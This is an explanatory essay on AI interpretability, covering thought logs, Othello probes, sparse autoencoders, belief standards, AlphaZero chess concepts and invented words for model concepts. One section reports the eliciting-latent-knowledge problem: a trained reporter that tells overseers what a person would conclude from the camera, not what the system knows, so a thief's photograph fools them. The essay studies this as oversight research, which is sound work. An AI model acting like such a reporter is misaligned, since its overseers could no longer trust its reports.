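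A story in *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) suggests that a full record of an AI system's calculations is not enough to show what it believes. Lucie applies for a mortgage, an AI system called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550, and the bank turns her down. SmartCredit is a neural network, a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit combines numbers from the layer before and passes on the result. The bank offers to show Lucie every step of the calculation, which runs through ten layers of 128 units with about 150,000 connections between them. She points to a unit in the middle and asks what its first output, 13,483, has to do with her. The bank can explain how the network arrived at this number, but not what it means.

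### A log of thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes turning such records into lists of what a system believes and wants. He calls this propositional interpretability because philosophers call the content of a belief or desire a proposition. A list of the concepts a system is using would not be enough, because a system in which *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even when the proposition is clear, it matters greatly whether the system believes that a war has started or has this as a goal.

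Ideally, looking inside an AI system would produce a thought log, a record of attitudes such as its beliefs and goals. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move. No log could be complete, because anyone who believes that it is raining is also disposed to believe endlessly many other things, such as that it is raining or snowing. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, or those that meet some search criterion. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, he also counts states that are only somewhat like beliefs and desires. In this broad sense, even a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal of bringing it to 70.

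To write the log, we need to know what gives an internal state its content. Chalmers finds two main ideas in theories of content. According to the information criterion, a state represents cats if it occurs when cats are present, under the right conditions, such as those in which the system learned. According to the use criterion, it represents cats if it leads to further processing and behaviour directed at cats. The information criterion works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. The use criterion handles those better but often leaves several interpretations open, so theories increasingly combine the two.

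In his entries for Karl, Lewis used a sentence in our language or Karl's to give the content of each belief. Chalmers adds that a system might have attitudes to propositions that neither language can express. We might need new notation for these, and it might capture them imperfectly. But new notation helps only readers who can learn what it stands for; a symbol for grave stones would not have let the researchers by the river think what the sisters thought.

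### Black tile on e4

Researchers have already read propositions from inside one small system, a language model trained on the game Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves, such as "F4", without the rules or any statement that there was a board, and learned to predict a legal next move.

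After training, its first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. It had not simply memorised games, because a model trained without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, did almost as well. Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the model:

1. They ran the model on many games and recorded its activations, the numbers its units pass on as it works. Each layer has 512 of them for each move.
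2. From the rules, they worked out whether each square was black, white or empty at that point in the game.
3. For each square, they trained a separate program, called a probe, to predict this label from the activations alone. They used 80% of the cases for training.
4. They tested the probes on the other 20%. If the probe for e4 gives "black", a researcher can enter "black tile on e4" in the log.
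5. They altered the activations until the probe for one square gave a different answer, let the model continue, and checked whether its predicted moves were legal on the altered board.

The best probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, while similar probes on an untrained model were wrong about 26% of the time, so the trained model's activations carry information about the board. The last step tests whether the model uses this information by altering the activations. If the alterations had made no difference, the model's predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors per board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves left out, but they averaged 0.12. The method worked even for boards that could never arise in a legal game. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retested the idea on seven families of models and also supports it.

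This is better evidence than Davidson's interpreter could have, because Li and colleagues could change what the model represented about one square without changing anything else. The interpreter had to wait for the rain to stop to find out what Sela would say without it.

### Who chooses the labels?

The researchers chose the labels, and other labels turned out to work better. Li and colleagues had needed fairly complicated probes because a simple linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, did badly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tried linear probes again with different labels, calling a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

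| Kind of probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| More complicated | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Suppose the model represents whether the disc on e4 belongs to the player about to move. A black disc there is "mine" when Black is to move and "yours" when White is, so no fixed weighting of the activations for "mine" and "yours" will pick out black discs throughout the game. A linear probe could still find the empty squares. On average about half the squares are empty, so a probe that identified all of these and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 75% of the time, as the simple probes were.

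The first set of labels was not exactly wrong, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "mine" into "black" or "white", much as Alice could convert Bob's odds into probabilities. A log entry such as "black tile on e4" would have described the board correctly, but in terms the model did not use. Labeling discs "mine" or "yours" also made it easier to change the model's moves. Nanda and colleagues could switch a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, with only 0.10 errors per board.

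Even the better labels did not explain everything the model did. In the second half of the game, it often had all the legal moves right before the layer where the whole board could be decoded. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it had an easier method for nearly full boards. They were also surprised to find that the activations recorded which discs had just changed colour. They found this only because they thought to test for it.

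All these researchers knew how to play Othello. Suppose the model had instead learned from Plutonian games whose rules and board nobody on Earth had ever seen. We could record all its activations but would have no labels for training a probe. Chalmers makes a related point about more ordinary cases: researchers can train a probe for a proposition only if they already know when it is true, which is easy in a board game but much harder elsewhere.

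More complicated probes would not solve this problem, and they create another, because a powerful enough probe may work out the answer itself even if the model never does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a check in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well with these, its success with the real labels means little. The paper also reports that, with complicated enough ways of matching, even an untrained network can be matched to almost any algorithm. Putnam's argument about words therefore applies to activations too. Researchers who prefer simple probes are relying on something like Lewis's answer to Putnam, that some candidate meanings are better than others before anyone looks at the data.

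### Finding features without labels

A sparse autoencoder is meant to find a model's categories without anyone choosing labels in advance. Researchers turned to this method because single units rarely correspond to single concepts. One unit may respond to several unrelated things, apparently because a model packs more categories into its activations than it has units. The autoencoder is a second network, which rewrites a list of activations *h* as a sum of patterns:

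*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern and each *z* is the strength of that pattern on this occasion. In a common version, training adjusts the patterns and strengths to make

‖*h* − Σ *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ‖² + λ Σ |*z*ᵢ|

as small as possible. The first part measures how badly the sum reproduces the activations. The second is a penalty, with its weight set by λ, which pushes most of the strengths to zero. In a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that Chalmers discusses, the largest autoencoder had 34 million patterns, of which only about 100 were active at a time.

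A person or another model then looks at the texts that activate a pattern and names it. One of Claude's patterns was active for text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers strengthened it, Claude talked obsessively about the bridge. The pattern meets the information and use criteria, though other bridges could also activate it. A name can suggest more than the evidence supports. Another pattern was active when Claude was sycophantic, but as Chalmers points out, people can flatter others without having the concept of flattery.

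Some definitions of "feature", the usual word for what these patterns are supposed to capture, exclude concepts we cannot understand. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) defines features as activation patterns that can be interpreted, and Barez and colleagues use the word for representations that correspond to a human-interpretable concept. These definitions are convenient, but they resemble a very short argument that Davidson found unsatisfactory, which holds that an activity we cannot interpret is not speech. If uninterpretable patterns don't count as features, we learn nothing about the model from the claim that we can interpret every feature.

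So it is more useful to ask how many of the *patterns* nobody can name. In the 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, just under half seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting. The others are not necessarily millions of concepts foreign to us, because results from 2026 suggest that many patterns reflect the autoencoder more than the model.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested four leading autoencoder designs on artificial data built from known features. Three of the designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7% to 9% of the features. With real activations, autoencoders whose patterns or strengths were partly fixed at random scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. If people can name random patterns almost as easily as trained ones, being able to name a pattern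 is poor evidence that the model uses it.

The patterns also depend on the random numbers that training starts with. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half recur when researchers retrain the same autoencoder on the same data. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the patterns that recurred were much easier to describe. They were about 4.5 times as likely as the unstable ones to have descriptions that picked out new examples perfectly. The unstable patterns mostly seemed to concern capital letters, punctuation and short strings of letters. Their instability makes it less likely that they are the model's own concepts, whether or not we have names for them.

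People can mislabel even a stable pattern. For example, a pattern might be active for most words that start with "s" but not for "short", because "short" has its own pattern. The label "starts with s" would be right nearly every time, but the actual category is "starts with s, except the word 'short'". That category looks more like a side effect of the penalty for using too many patterns than a foreign concept.

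To show that an unnamed pattern corresponds to a real concept, researchers would have to find it again in new autoencoders and show that changing it alters the model's behaviour in a regular way. They could do both without being able to say what the concept was, as the visitors did with the sisters' grave stones.

### Asking a model to describe the numbers

A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, has a model put a list of activations directly into words, then tests whether the activations can be rebuilt from those words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that passing this test shows only that the description contains enough information to recreate the activations. The description could still be false about what the activations do. The paper compares this to a chess-playing machine built to impress the Empress Maria Theresa. The machine did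 win games, but a hidden person chose the moves, not the clockwork that the inventor showed by opening its doors before a game.

Barez and colleagues describe a related problem with programs trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Such a program may reconstruct the model's input text from the activations, then base its answers on what anyone might infer from that text. Recent studies found that this shortcut is common. The resulting answers would be fluent and often true, but they would not show how the model had understood the text.

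### When does a state count as a belief?

Even if a probe can distinguish true sentences from false ones, we still need a reason to say that it has found what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for this, all of which are matters of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the state should mostly match the truth on questions where we expect the model to be right. Herrmann and Levinstein connect this with Davidson's principle of charity. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the model's training, which would be closer to Lewis, but thought this would be much harder to test. Accuracy alone is too weak a condition. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were right about sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" more than 80%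 of the time on some topics. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40% and 60%, which showed that the probes had not found the difference between true and false.

Coherence means that the state should be logically consistent and stay the same when a sentence is reworded. If the model strongly believes that Paris is in France, the same method should show that it strongly disbelieves that Paris is not in France. An advantage of this condition is that we can test it without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent believer's probabilities for the two should add up to 1. Collin Burns and colleagues used this idea in 2022 to train a probe without labels, but that probe also failed with negated sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that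 too many other properties are coherent, such as whether most Westerners believe a sentence.

Uniformity means that the same method of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and everything else. Some weak evidence against this is that the activations for true and false statements seem to differ in one way for positive sentences about cities and in another for negative ones. Finally, use means that the state should affect what the model does in the way a belief would. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If the model stops choosing the umbrella when she changes the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, she has evidence that the model was using that state.

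Together these conditions are much harder to satisfy by accident than any one of them. Herrmann and Levinstein also require the state to be useful to *us*. They accept that a state might play the role of a belief inside a model but be too hard for us to interpret or measure, and they would not count it as a belief. This makes sense for engineers who want a working test, but the failure of every state to pass doesn't show that a model has no beliefs of a certain kind. If a model tracked the truth in a different way for every topic, it would fail the test of uniformity until we had a theory of where to look, and would then pass even though the model had not changed.

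### Two reporters

Someone might train a model to answer questions about what it knows instead of reading its states. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, explained in 2021 why this is difficult. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. They train a second system, the reporter, to use the first system's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", and they reward answers that match their own.

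*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the two kinds of reporter that might result. A direct translator reports what the system represents. A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the evidence people can see.

| What has happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief has taken it | An empty stand | No | No |
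| A thief has taken it and put a photograph in front of the camera | The diamond | No | Yes |

If the training examples are all like the first two, both reporters get every answer right, so training doesn't favor either one. If a photograph sometimes fooled the people during training, the human simulator would match the people's answers better than the other reporter would.

Nora could use new boats to decide between two explanations of Tom's answers because she could see the rudder posts herself. But the two reporters would give different answers only when people are wrong about the diamond. Researchers can stage a few thefts and check the answers, but they can't stage tricks that they would never think of or couldn't recognize.

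Reading the activations directly does not avoid the difficulty. The beliefs a human observer would hold are also coherent and usually accurate, so a probe could find those instead of what the system itself represents.

The problem is still open. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to avoid it by training a model with evaluators ranging from poor to good and telling the model how reliable each one is. Users later ask the model to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This could work if the model learns that better evaluators want answers closer to the truth. But no one can provide examples graded by an ideal evaluator, so the model might learn only to satisfy the best evaluator used in training.

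In the example, people and the system share the concept of a diamond and differ only in what they know about this one. If the system represented the vault using categories that people lacked, even an honest reporter would have to choose the nearest human words.

### What makes a number mean anything?

Lucie also asked why the number 550 is an assessment of her credit. The bank replied that the network had learned from millions of old cases, each with a score from a human assessor. With different training, the same program could have predicted people's favourite films. Suppose that, by coincidence, a film company's network had exactly the same connections and produced 550 from the same list of numbers. If training helps determine what an output is about, one 550 is about credit and the other is about films, and nobody could discover this by comparing the insides of the two networks.

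Externalism is the view that the content of a thought depends partly on things outside the thinker. Chalmers illustrates it with Hilary Putnam's imaginary planet, where the rivers and seas contain a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. When people there say "water", they are talking about their own liquid, even if the insides of their heads are just like ours. Chalmers thinks a thought log could account for this by including facts about the surroundings or by using descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here". Either way, an interpreter needs slightly more than a complete record of the system's activations.

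Cappelen and Dever are externalists about AI, but they think existing theories are too specific to humans. Davidson's method, for example, needs a speaker with beliefs and desires, and an AI system may have nothing like desires. In their later paper, they consider whether an AI might have an alien metasemantics, in which the facts that give its states their content differ in kind from the facts that give our words and thoughts theirs. If so, a system that printed the English sentence "Lucie is high risk" might not mean that Lucie is high risk. Interpreters would still have some evidence of what it meant, because people build such systems for human purposes.

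One objection is that this flexibility allows too much. The owner of a pet rock could claim that the rock is thinking about Lucie's mortgage, and that its thoughts get their content in a way unrelated to how ours do. If there are no limits on what can fix content, it is hard to say why the owner is wrong.

Cappelen and Dever look for limits in what they call meta-metasemantics, an account of what makes one theory of content the right one for a given kind of system. In 2021 they suggested that the right theory should maximise the interpreter's knowledge. A bank that treats SmartCredit's outputs as credit scores can learn who is likely to repay a loan. The rock fails this standard because someone who treats its position on the shelf as an opinion learns nothing about Lucie.

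The suggestion works less well for the systems that would be hardest to understand. If the interpreter has to be a human being, a system whose states carried information that no human could take in would have no better claim to beliefs than the rock. But the two would still differ in a way that did not depend on what anyone could learn. When Li and colleagues changed the Othello model's activations for a single square, its moves changed to suit the new board. Someone who had never heard of Othello could still see that the moves had changed systematically. The owner could not produce an effect like that by changing his rock.

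## Do AI systems use concepts that people lack, and can people learn them?

Li and colleagues could find a representation of the Othello board in their model because they knew the game and could label the state of each square. A system that plays better than any person may use concepts that no player has, in which case nobody can label examples of them.

An unfamiliar pattern inside such a system is *merely unnamed* if people have the concept but no word for it. It is *learnable* if they lack the concept but could acquire it. It is *describable only* if they can say what the concept does but can't think with it, as was true of the visiting researchers and the grave stones. Often there isn't enough evidence to tell which of these applies, and the case is *undecided*.

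### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without using human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from its neural network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players don't have.

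The researchers first checked whether AlphaZero was likely to have concepts that people lack. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through its network, and counted how many independent patterns of activation each set produced. In one late layer the counts were 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters', and in another 6,771 and 6,544. These counts are only a rough guide, because a pattern of activation need not be a concept. The network also learned from AlphaZero's own games, so it may respond in more varied ways to familiar kinds of position.

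The search for particular concepts had four steps:

1. **Choosing positions.** The researchers took positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were only 75 rating points apart, so the disagreement probably reflected something AlphaZero had learned late.
2. **Comparing plans.** AlphaZero explores many continuations before it moves. For each position, the researchers looked for a list of weights *v* that, applied to the activations *z*, gave a higher total *v*·*z* at every step of the chosen continuation than at the same step of worse ones. (For plans that avoid something, the total had to be lower.) Among the lists that worked, they took the one with the smallest Σ|*v*ᵢ|, which tends to involve few units.
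3. **Testing whether another system could learn it.** They found new positions that fitted the same list and took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the right move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
4. **Testing for novelty.** They tried to rebuild each remaining list from the main patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which eliminated another 27.1%.

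Fewer than 2 in 100 candidate concepts remained after filtering. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of them. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

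| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterward. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but results this uneven would normally give a standard error of at least 0.3. If studying had no effect and each of the ten scores that changed was equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would rise about 5% of the time. So the improvement is probably real, but the evidence is modest.

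The cause of the grandmasters' improvement is less clear. They might have improved just as much by studying AlphaZero's solutions to random positions. The researchers tested this on earlier versions of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions, but not on people. The researchers acknowledge that the study may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves, though they think players of this strength do that anyway.

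In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoked a black pawn into attacking it, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the defences of Black's king, which made it worthwhile for White to give up a queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice close to its own king. After studying, the grandmaster who had solved none of the four puzzles for this concept solved two of the four new ones.

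Strong players already know how to provoke a weakness and sacrifice a queen. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what the two puzzles have in common, and suggest that AlphaZero may differ from people partly in giving less weight to the value of pieces and switching more readily from one side of the board to the other. If those are the only differences, the grandmasters may have had every concept they needed and merely underestimated how often such plans work. Their mistake would then be like Tom's if he had meant the same as Nora by "yawl" but been wrong about the masts.

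The study therefore gives some support to the view that people can learn these concepts, although people may already have had some of them without naming them. It provides little evidence about whether people could learn *all* of AlphaZero's concepts, because the researchers kept only those they could first teach to another version of AlphaZero, so the hardest to teach probably never reached the grandmasters. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), nonetheless describes AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

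### Predicting the system's answers

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose a more direct test of whether someone has understood a machine's concept. A player might talk with a chess system about "concept 23", look at the system's examples and take its quizzes. She would then say which new positions the concept applies to, and the researchers would compare her answers with the system's.

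The grandmasters had a different task, because every position they saw illustrated some concept and they only had to find the move. To use this test, the researchers would have to mix in positions where the concept doesn't apply. A player who had merely become bolder about sacrifices might do well on the original puzzles, but she would see the concept in the added positions too.

The test needs some safeguards. A person may rely on a clue that usually accompanies the concept, so the new cases should include some where only one of the two is present, like Nora's 20 extra boats. The person also has to judge the cases unaided, since the researchers by the river could have passed the test by running their computer program. Even someone who passes unaided may not know what follows from the concept, so it would help to ask for the next move as well.

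When nobody can get a system to identify where its concept applies, Kim and colleagues would check whether learning about the concept helps people with some task, such as raising their chess rating. This is much weaker evidence that people have learned the concept, since a rating can rise for many reasons. Kim and colleagues also suggest using language models in place of human learners while researchers develop a teaching method, because experiments with people are slow and expensive. That may be practical, but a language model's success would not show that people can learn the concept, since two language models might share a concept that people could never acquire.

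### Words for a model's concepts

Schut and colleagues used puzzles because they had no words for what they wanted to teach. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers should coin new words for such concepts. A new word would also remind them that a machine's concept may not match the human one it resembles. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" in a network. The familiar label makes it easy to forget that the neuron may respond to something other than what people call sentiment.

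Their method teaches a new word to a language model. The model stores every word as an embedding, a list of numbers, so the researchers give the new word its own. They write prompts that contain the word and pair each with one response to encourage and one to discourage. Training then adjusts only the new embedding until the model favours the encouraged responses. When a prompt doesn't contain the word, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

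Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried this on Gemma, a Google language model. Two of their words taught it human concepts:

- **Length.** Gemma never met the limits when asked to ensure that a response had, say, 600 to 1,000 words. It did so much more often with the new word in place of "ensure".
- **Variety.** Asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so that even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. Random guessing would reach 69% after 10 guesses. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

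The third word was meant to express Gemma's own concept of a good response. Gemma wrote several responses to each request and scored them, and the researchers trained the word on the contrast between the highest and lowest scorers. When they used the word to ask for extremely good responses, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for responses that were extremely *not* good. The good responses were effusive, and the example of a bad one was a refusal to give a recipe for tiramisu. If that is the concept the word expresses, people already have it and lacked only a word for it.

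Training the word gave Gemma a new way to respond, but it didn't give anyone a concept. A person who types the word, much like someone who says "gloobish", has to study the responses to find out what she is asking for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also accept that any machine concept may have a long English description, and they want new words mainly because long descriptions are clumsy. So their argument doesn't require any concept that people can't acquire.

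### What does the new word mean?

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) prompted the model Gemma to describe what its new words meant. They had trained a separate word for each of seven kinds of response, such as flattering, wrong or single-sentence answers, without giving the model a description of what any word was for. Yet when prompted about the word for wrong answers, its output described such answers as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

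A model can make up a definition, so they tested each one by putting it into the prompt in place of the word. The table shows how far each substitution moved Gemma from its ordinary behaviour (0%) to that of the training examples (100%). Gemma wrote the synonyms, and a stronger model wrote the descriptions from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire.

| What the word was trained to produce | New word | Description | Best synonym |
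|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering answers | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |

One of the odder synonyms was "lack", which Gemma gave in an informal experiment for a word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, but the concept it expresses is brevity, which everyone already has. An English speaker can learn this unfamiliar use of the word from a one-sentence explanation.

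In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) taught the model Mistral 7B a new word for answers suited to schoolchildren. When they asked the model what the word meant, its answers occasionally included other invented words, such as "poornessily", which it explained as making things simple for everyone. The researchers suspect that these were garbled versions of the new word. The trained word moved the model's answers 69% of the way to the training examples, while the plain English instructions used to write those examples moved them 86% of the way.

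Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for one less familiar concept, responses that are more probable under a stronger model, Gemini, than a reference response is. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time when asked with the new word, compared with 28% when it had five examples instead. We can define this concept exactly, but probably no one could apply it just by reading two responses, so at present it is only describable. Kim and colleagues' test could show whether it is learnable if people practised on pairs of responses and then tried to say which of two new ones is more probable under Gemini.

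### Making do with a similar content

The descriptions in the table are examples of what Cappelen and Dever call bridging, in which a similar content of ours stands in for the model's. Testing a description in a prompt measures only how well it gets Gemma to behave in a certain way, so a score near 100% doesn't mean that the contents match. The description of wrong answers overshot, producing answers even worse than the training examples, apparently because it included instructions to reply with random words, cut sentences short and misspell things. An answer can be fluent and still wrong, so anyone who took this description as a definition would misunderstand what a wrong answer is.

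To talk about AlphaZero's concepts, people also need a way to connect them to concepts they already have. Schut and colleagues describe one roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but say it is hard to label without oversimplifying. In their example position, most players would press their attack on the black king with a rook. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. The rough description helps a reader understand that move afterwards, but a player would need many examples and a good deal of practice to learn when to make a similar one.

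A bridge is enough when only the result matters, such as when someone wants shorter answers. It is less useful for deciding whether people can acquire a concept, because we can nearly always find some content of our own that is roughly similar.

### Patterns in photographs that people can't see

Image-recognition networks are an older and more puzzling case. Changing a photograph of a dog too slightly for people to notice can make a network classify it as a frog. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and his colleagues tested whether such changes are meaningless. They altered thousands of small photographs from ten categories so that a network misclassified each category as another, then relabelled each photograph to match the network's output. To a person, every new label was wrong. A second network trained only on these photographs correctly identified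 44% of ordinary photographs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

The second network must have learned this from the tiny changes, because everything a person would notice in the pictures pointed to the wrong answers. So the changes contained patterns that people can't see, but that also occur in ordinary photographs of frogs and help a network to recognize frogs.

Researchers disagree about whether the patterns are concepts. Preetum Nakkiran replied the same year with altered photographs that fooled one network but taught a second network nothing useful, so at least some such alterations only exploit a network's quirks. In 2020 the philosopher Cameron Buckner asked whether the useful patterns are something scientists could properly investigate or just artefacts of how networks process images. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim mention adversarial examples as a reason to doubt that people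 and machines will come to think alike as machines improve.

A pattern can be useful for prediction without being a concept. The sisters could also think about a grave stone they couldn't see, whereas a network that only labels pictures does nothing comparable. It is undecided whether these patterns are concepts. If they are, they are describable only, because people can find them with a computer and measure their effects.

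### Representations with no human counterpart

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether language models use distinctions that no human concept adequately captures. They call such distinctions xeno-representations, and separate them from ideas that people were merely unlikely to have. For example, other researchers have used AI to look for scientific hypotheses that make sense but that existing research communities would probably never propose. Scientists can understand and test such a hypothesis once someone writes it down, whereas a xeno-representation is difficult to write down in the first place.

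The definition leaves open whether people can learn xeno-representations. In places Pierucci and colleagues write about concepts that people are *incapable* of representing, which nobody could acquire. But their formal definition requires only that no adequate human concept is available, and they hope that people will eventually understand some of these representations. On that definition, anything new that the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero was a xeno-representation until they learned it. "Marru" would also have been one if Sela's interpreter had found it in a machine.

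Pierucci and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to think that AI systems could have concepts that people lack. Ten units that are each either on or off have 1,024 possible states, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to pick out some of those states, a number with 309 digits. Nobody could describe more than a tiny fraction of these groupings. But nearly all of them are arbitrary, and the argument doesn't show that a model uses any of the ones we can't describe. They recognise this and call whether a model does so an empirical question.

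They also ask why, if so much is possible, researchers keep finding familiar concepts inside models. They answer that most methods start from a human label or judge a result by whether people can name it. This criticism is fair, and it makes past findings weak evidence against xeno-representations. But the criticism isn't evidence that xeno-representations exist, since researchers would also find only familiar concepts if models had no others.

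To find a candidate, they would look for a pattern inside a model that meets three conditions:

- Researchers can find it again across many prompts and sets of data.
- Changing it has a specific effect on the model that random changes of the same size don't have.
- Attempts to say what it means give weak or conflicting answers, even though the pattern itself is stable.

Researchers would choose candidate patterns using one set of data and test them on another, to avoid mistaking a coincidence for an effect. They would then calculate how many times more probable the results are if a pattern has an effect of its own than if any disturbance would have produced the same results.

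The first two conditions are sensible, and ordinary interpretability research would benefit from applying them more strictly. The third can't distinguish a concept that people lack from one that nobody has recognized yet. A dozen people might give conflicting labels to a pattern until someone notices the simple rule behind it. None of the conditions tests whether a person could learn to apply the distinction after a year of practice. To show that people lack a candidate concept and not just a name for it, researchers would need to add a test like Kim and colleagues', and even then repeated failures might only mean that they had taught the concept badly.

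Pierucci and colleagues report no experiments of their own and say their examples are hypothetical. One is a pattern that makes words far apart in a text share a letter, which they admit people could describe completely. Another is whatever lies halfway between a model's representations of love and of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. This halfway point exists because the representations are lists of numbers, which we can average, but they say it matters only if the model uses it systematically.

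The closest thing to evidence cited for xeno-representations is earlier work on agents trained to cooperate. These agents sometimes develop signals that work almost perfectly for them but that people find hard to interpret. The signals may still express ordinary contents, as Linear B did before it was deciphered. It is not yet known whether any xeno-representations exist.

### A proof that experts could follow

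One possible test of whether AI systems think in concepts that people lack is whether their best work is hard for people to follow. Some of it isn't. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that human experts had gone through and understood an AI system's proof of a long-open conjecture about quantum computing. The experts therefore had the concepts in that proof already or could acquire them.

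Mathematicians who can follow a system's proof may not share the concepts the system used to find it. A proof has to justify each step in terms that others can check, but it can leave out how anyone came to think of that step. There may have been thousands of possible steps at each stage, and the system may have recognized the promising ones by features that no mathematician has noticed. Or it may have used the same concepts as mathematicians and tried more combinations. The finished proof would look the same either way. Checking it by computer doesn't show which happened, because a program can confirm every line without understanding any of them. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether people will increasingly be able to verify results before they understand them, and mention OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which about 10,000 agents produced along with a computer-checkable version.

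Any beginner at chess can read AlphaZero's move Bg5 and play it on a board, since it is written in human notation. But a world champion who looked at the same position chose a different move, and had to study AlphaZero's continuations to see what Bg5 was for.
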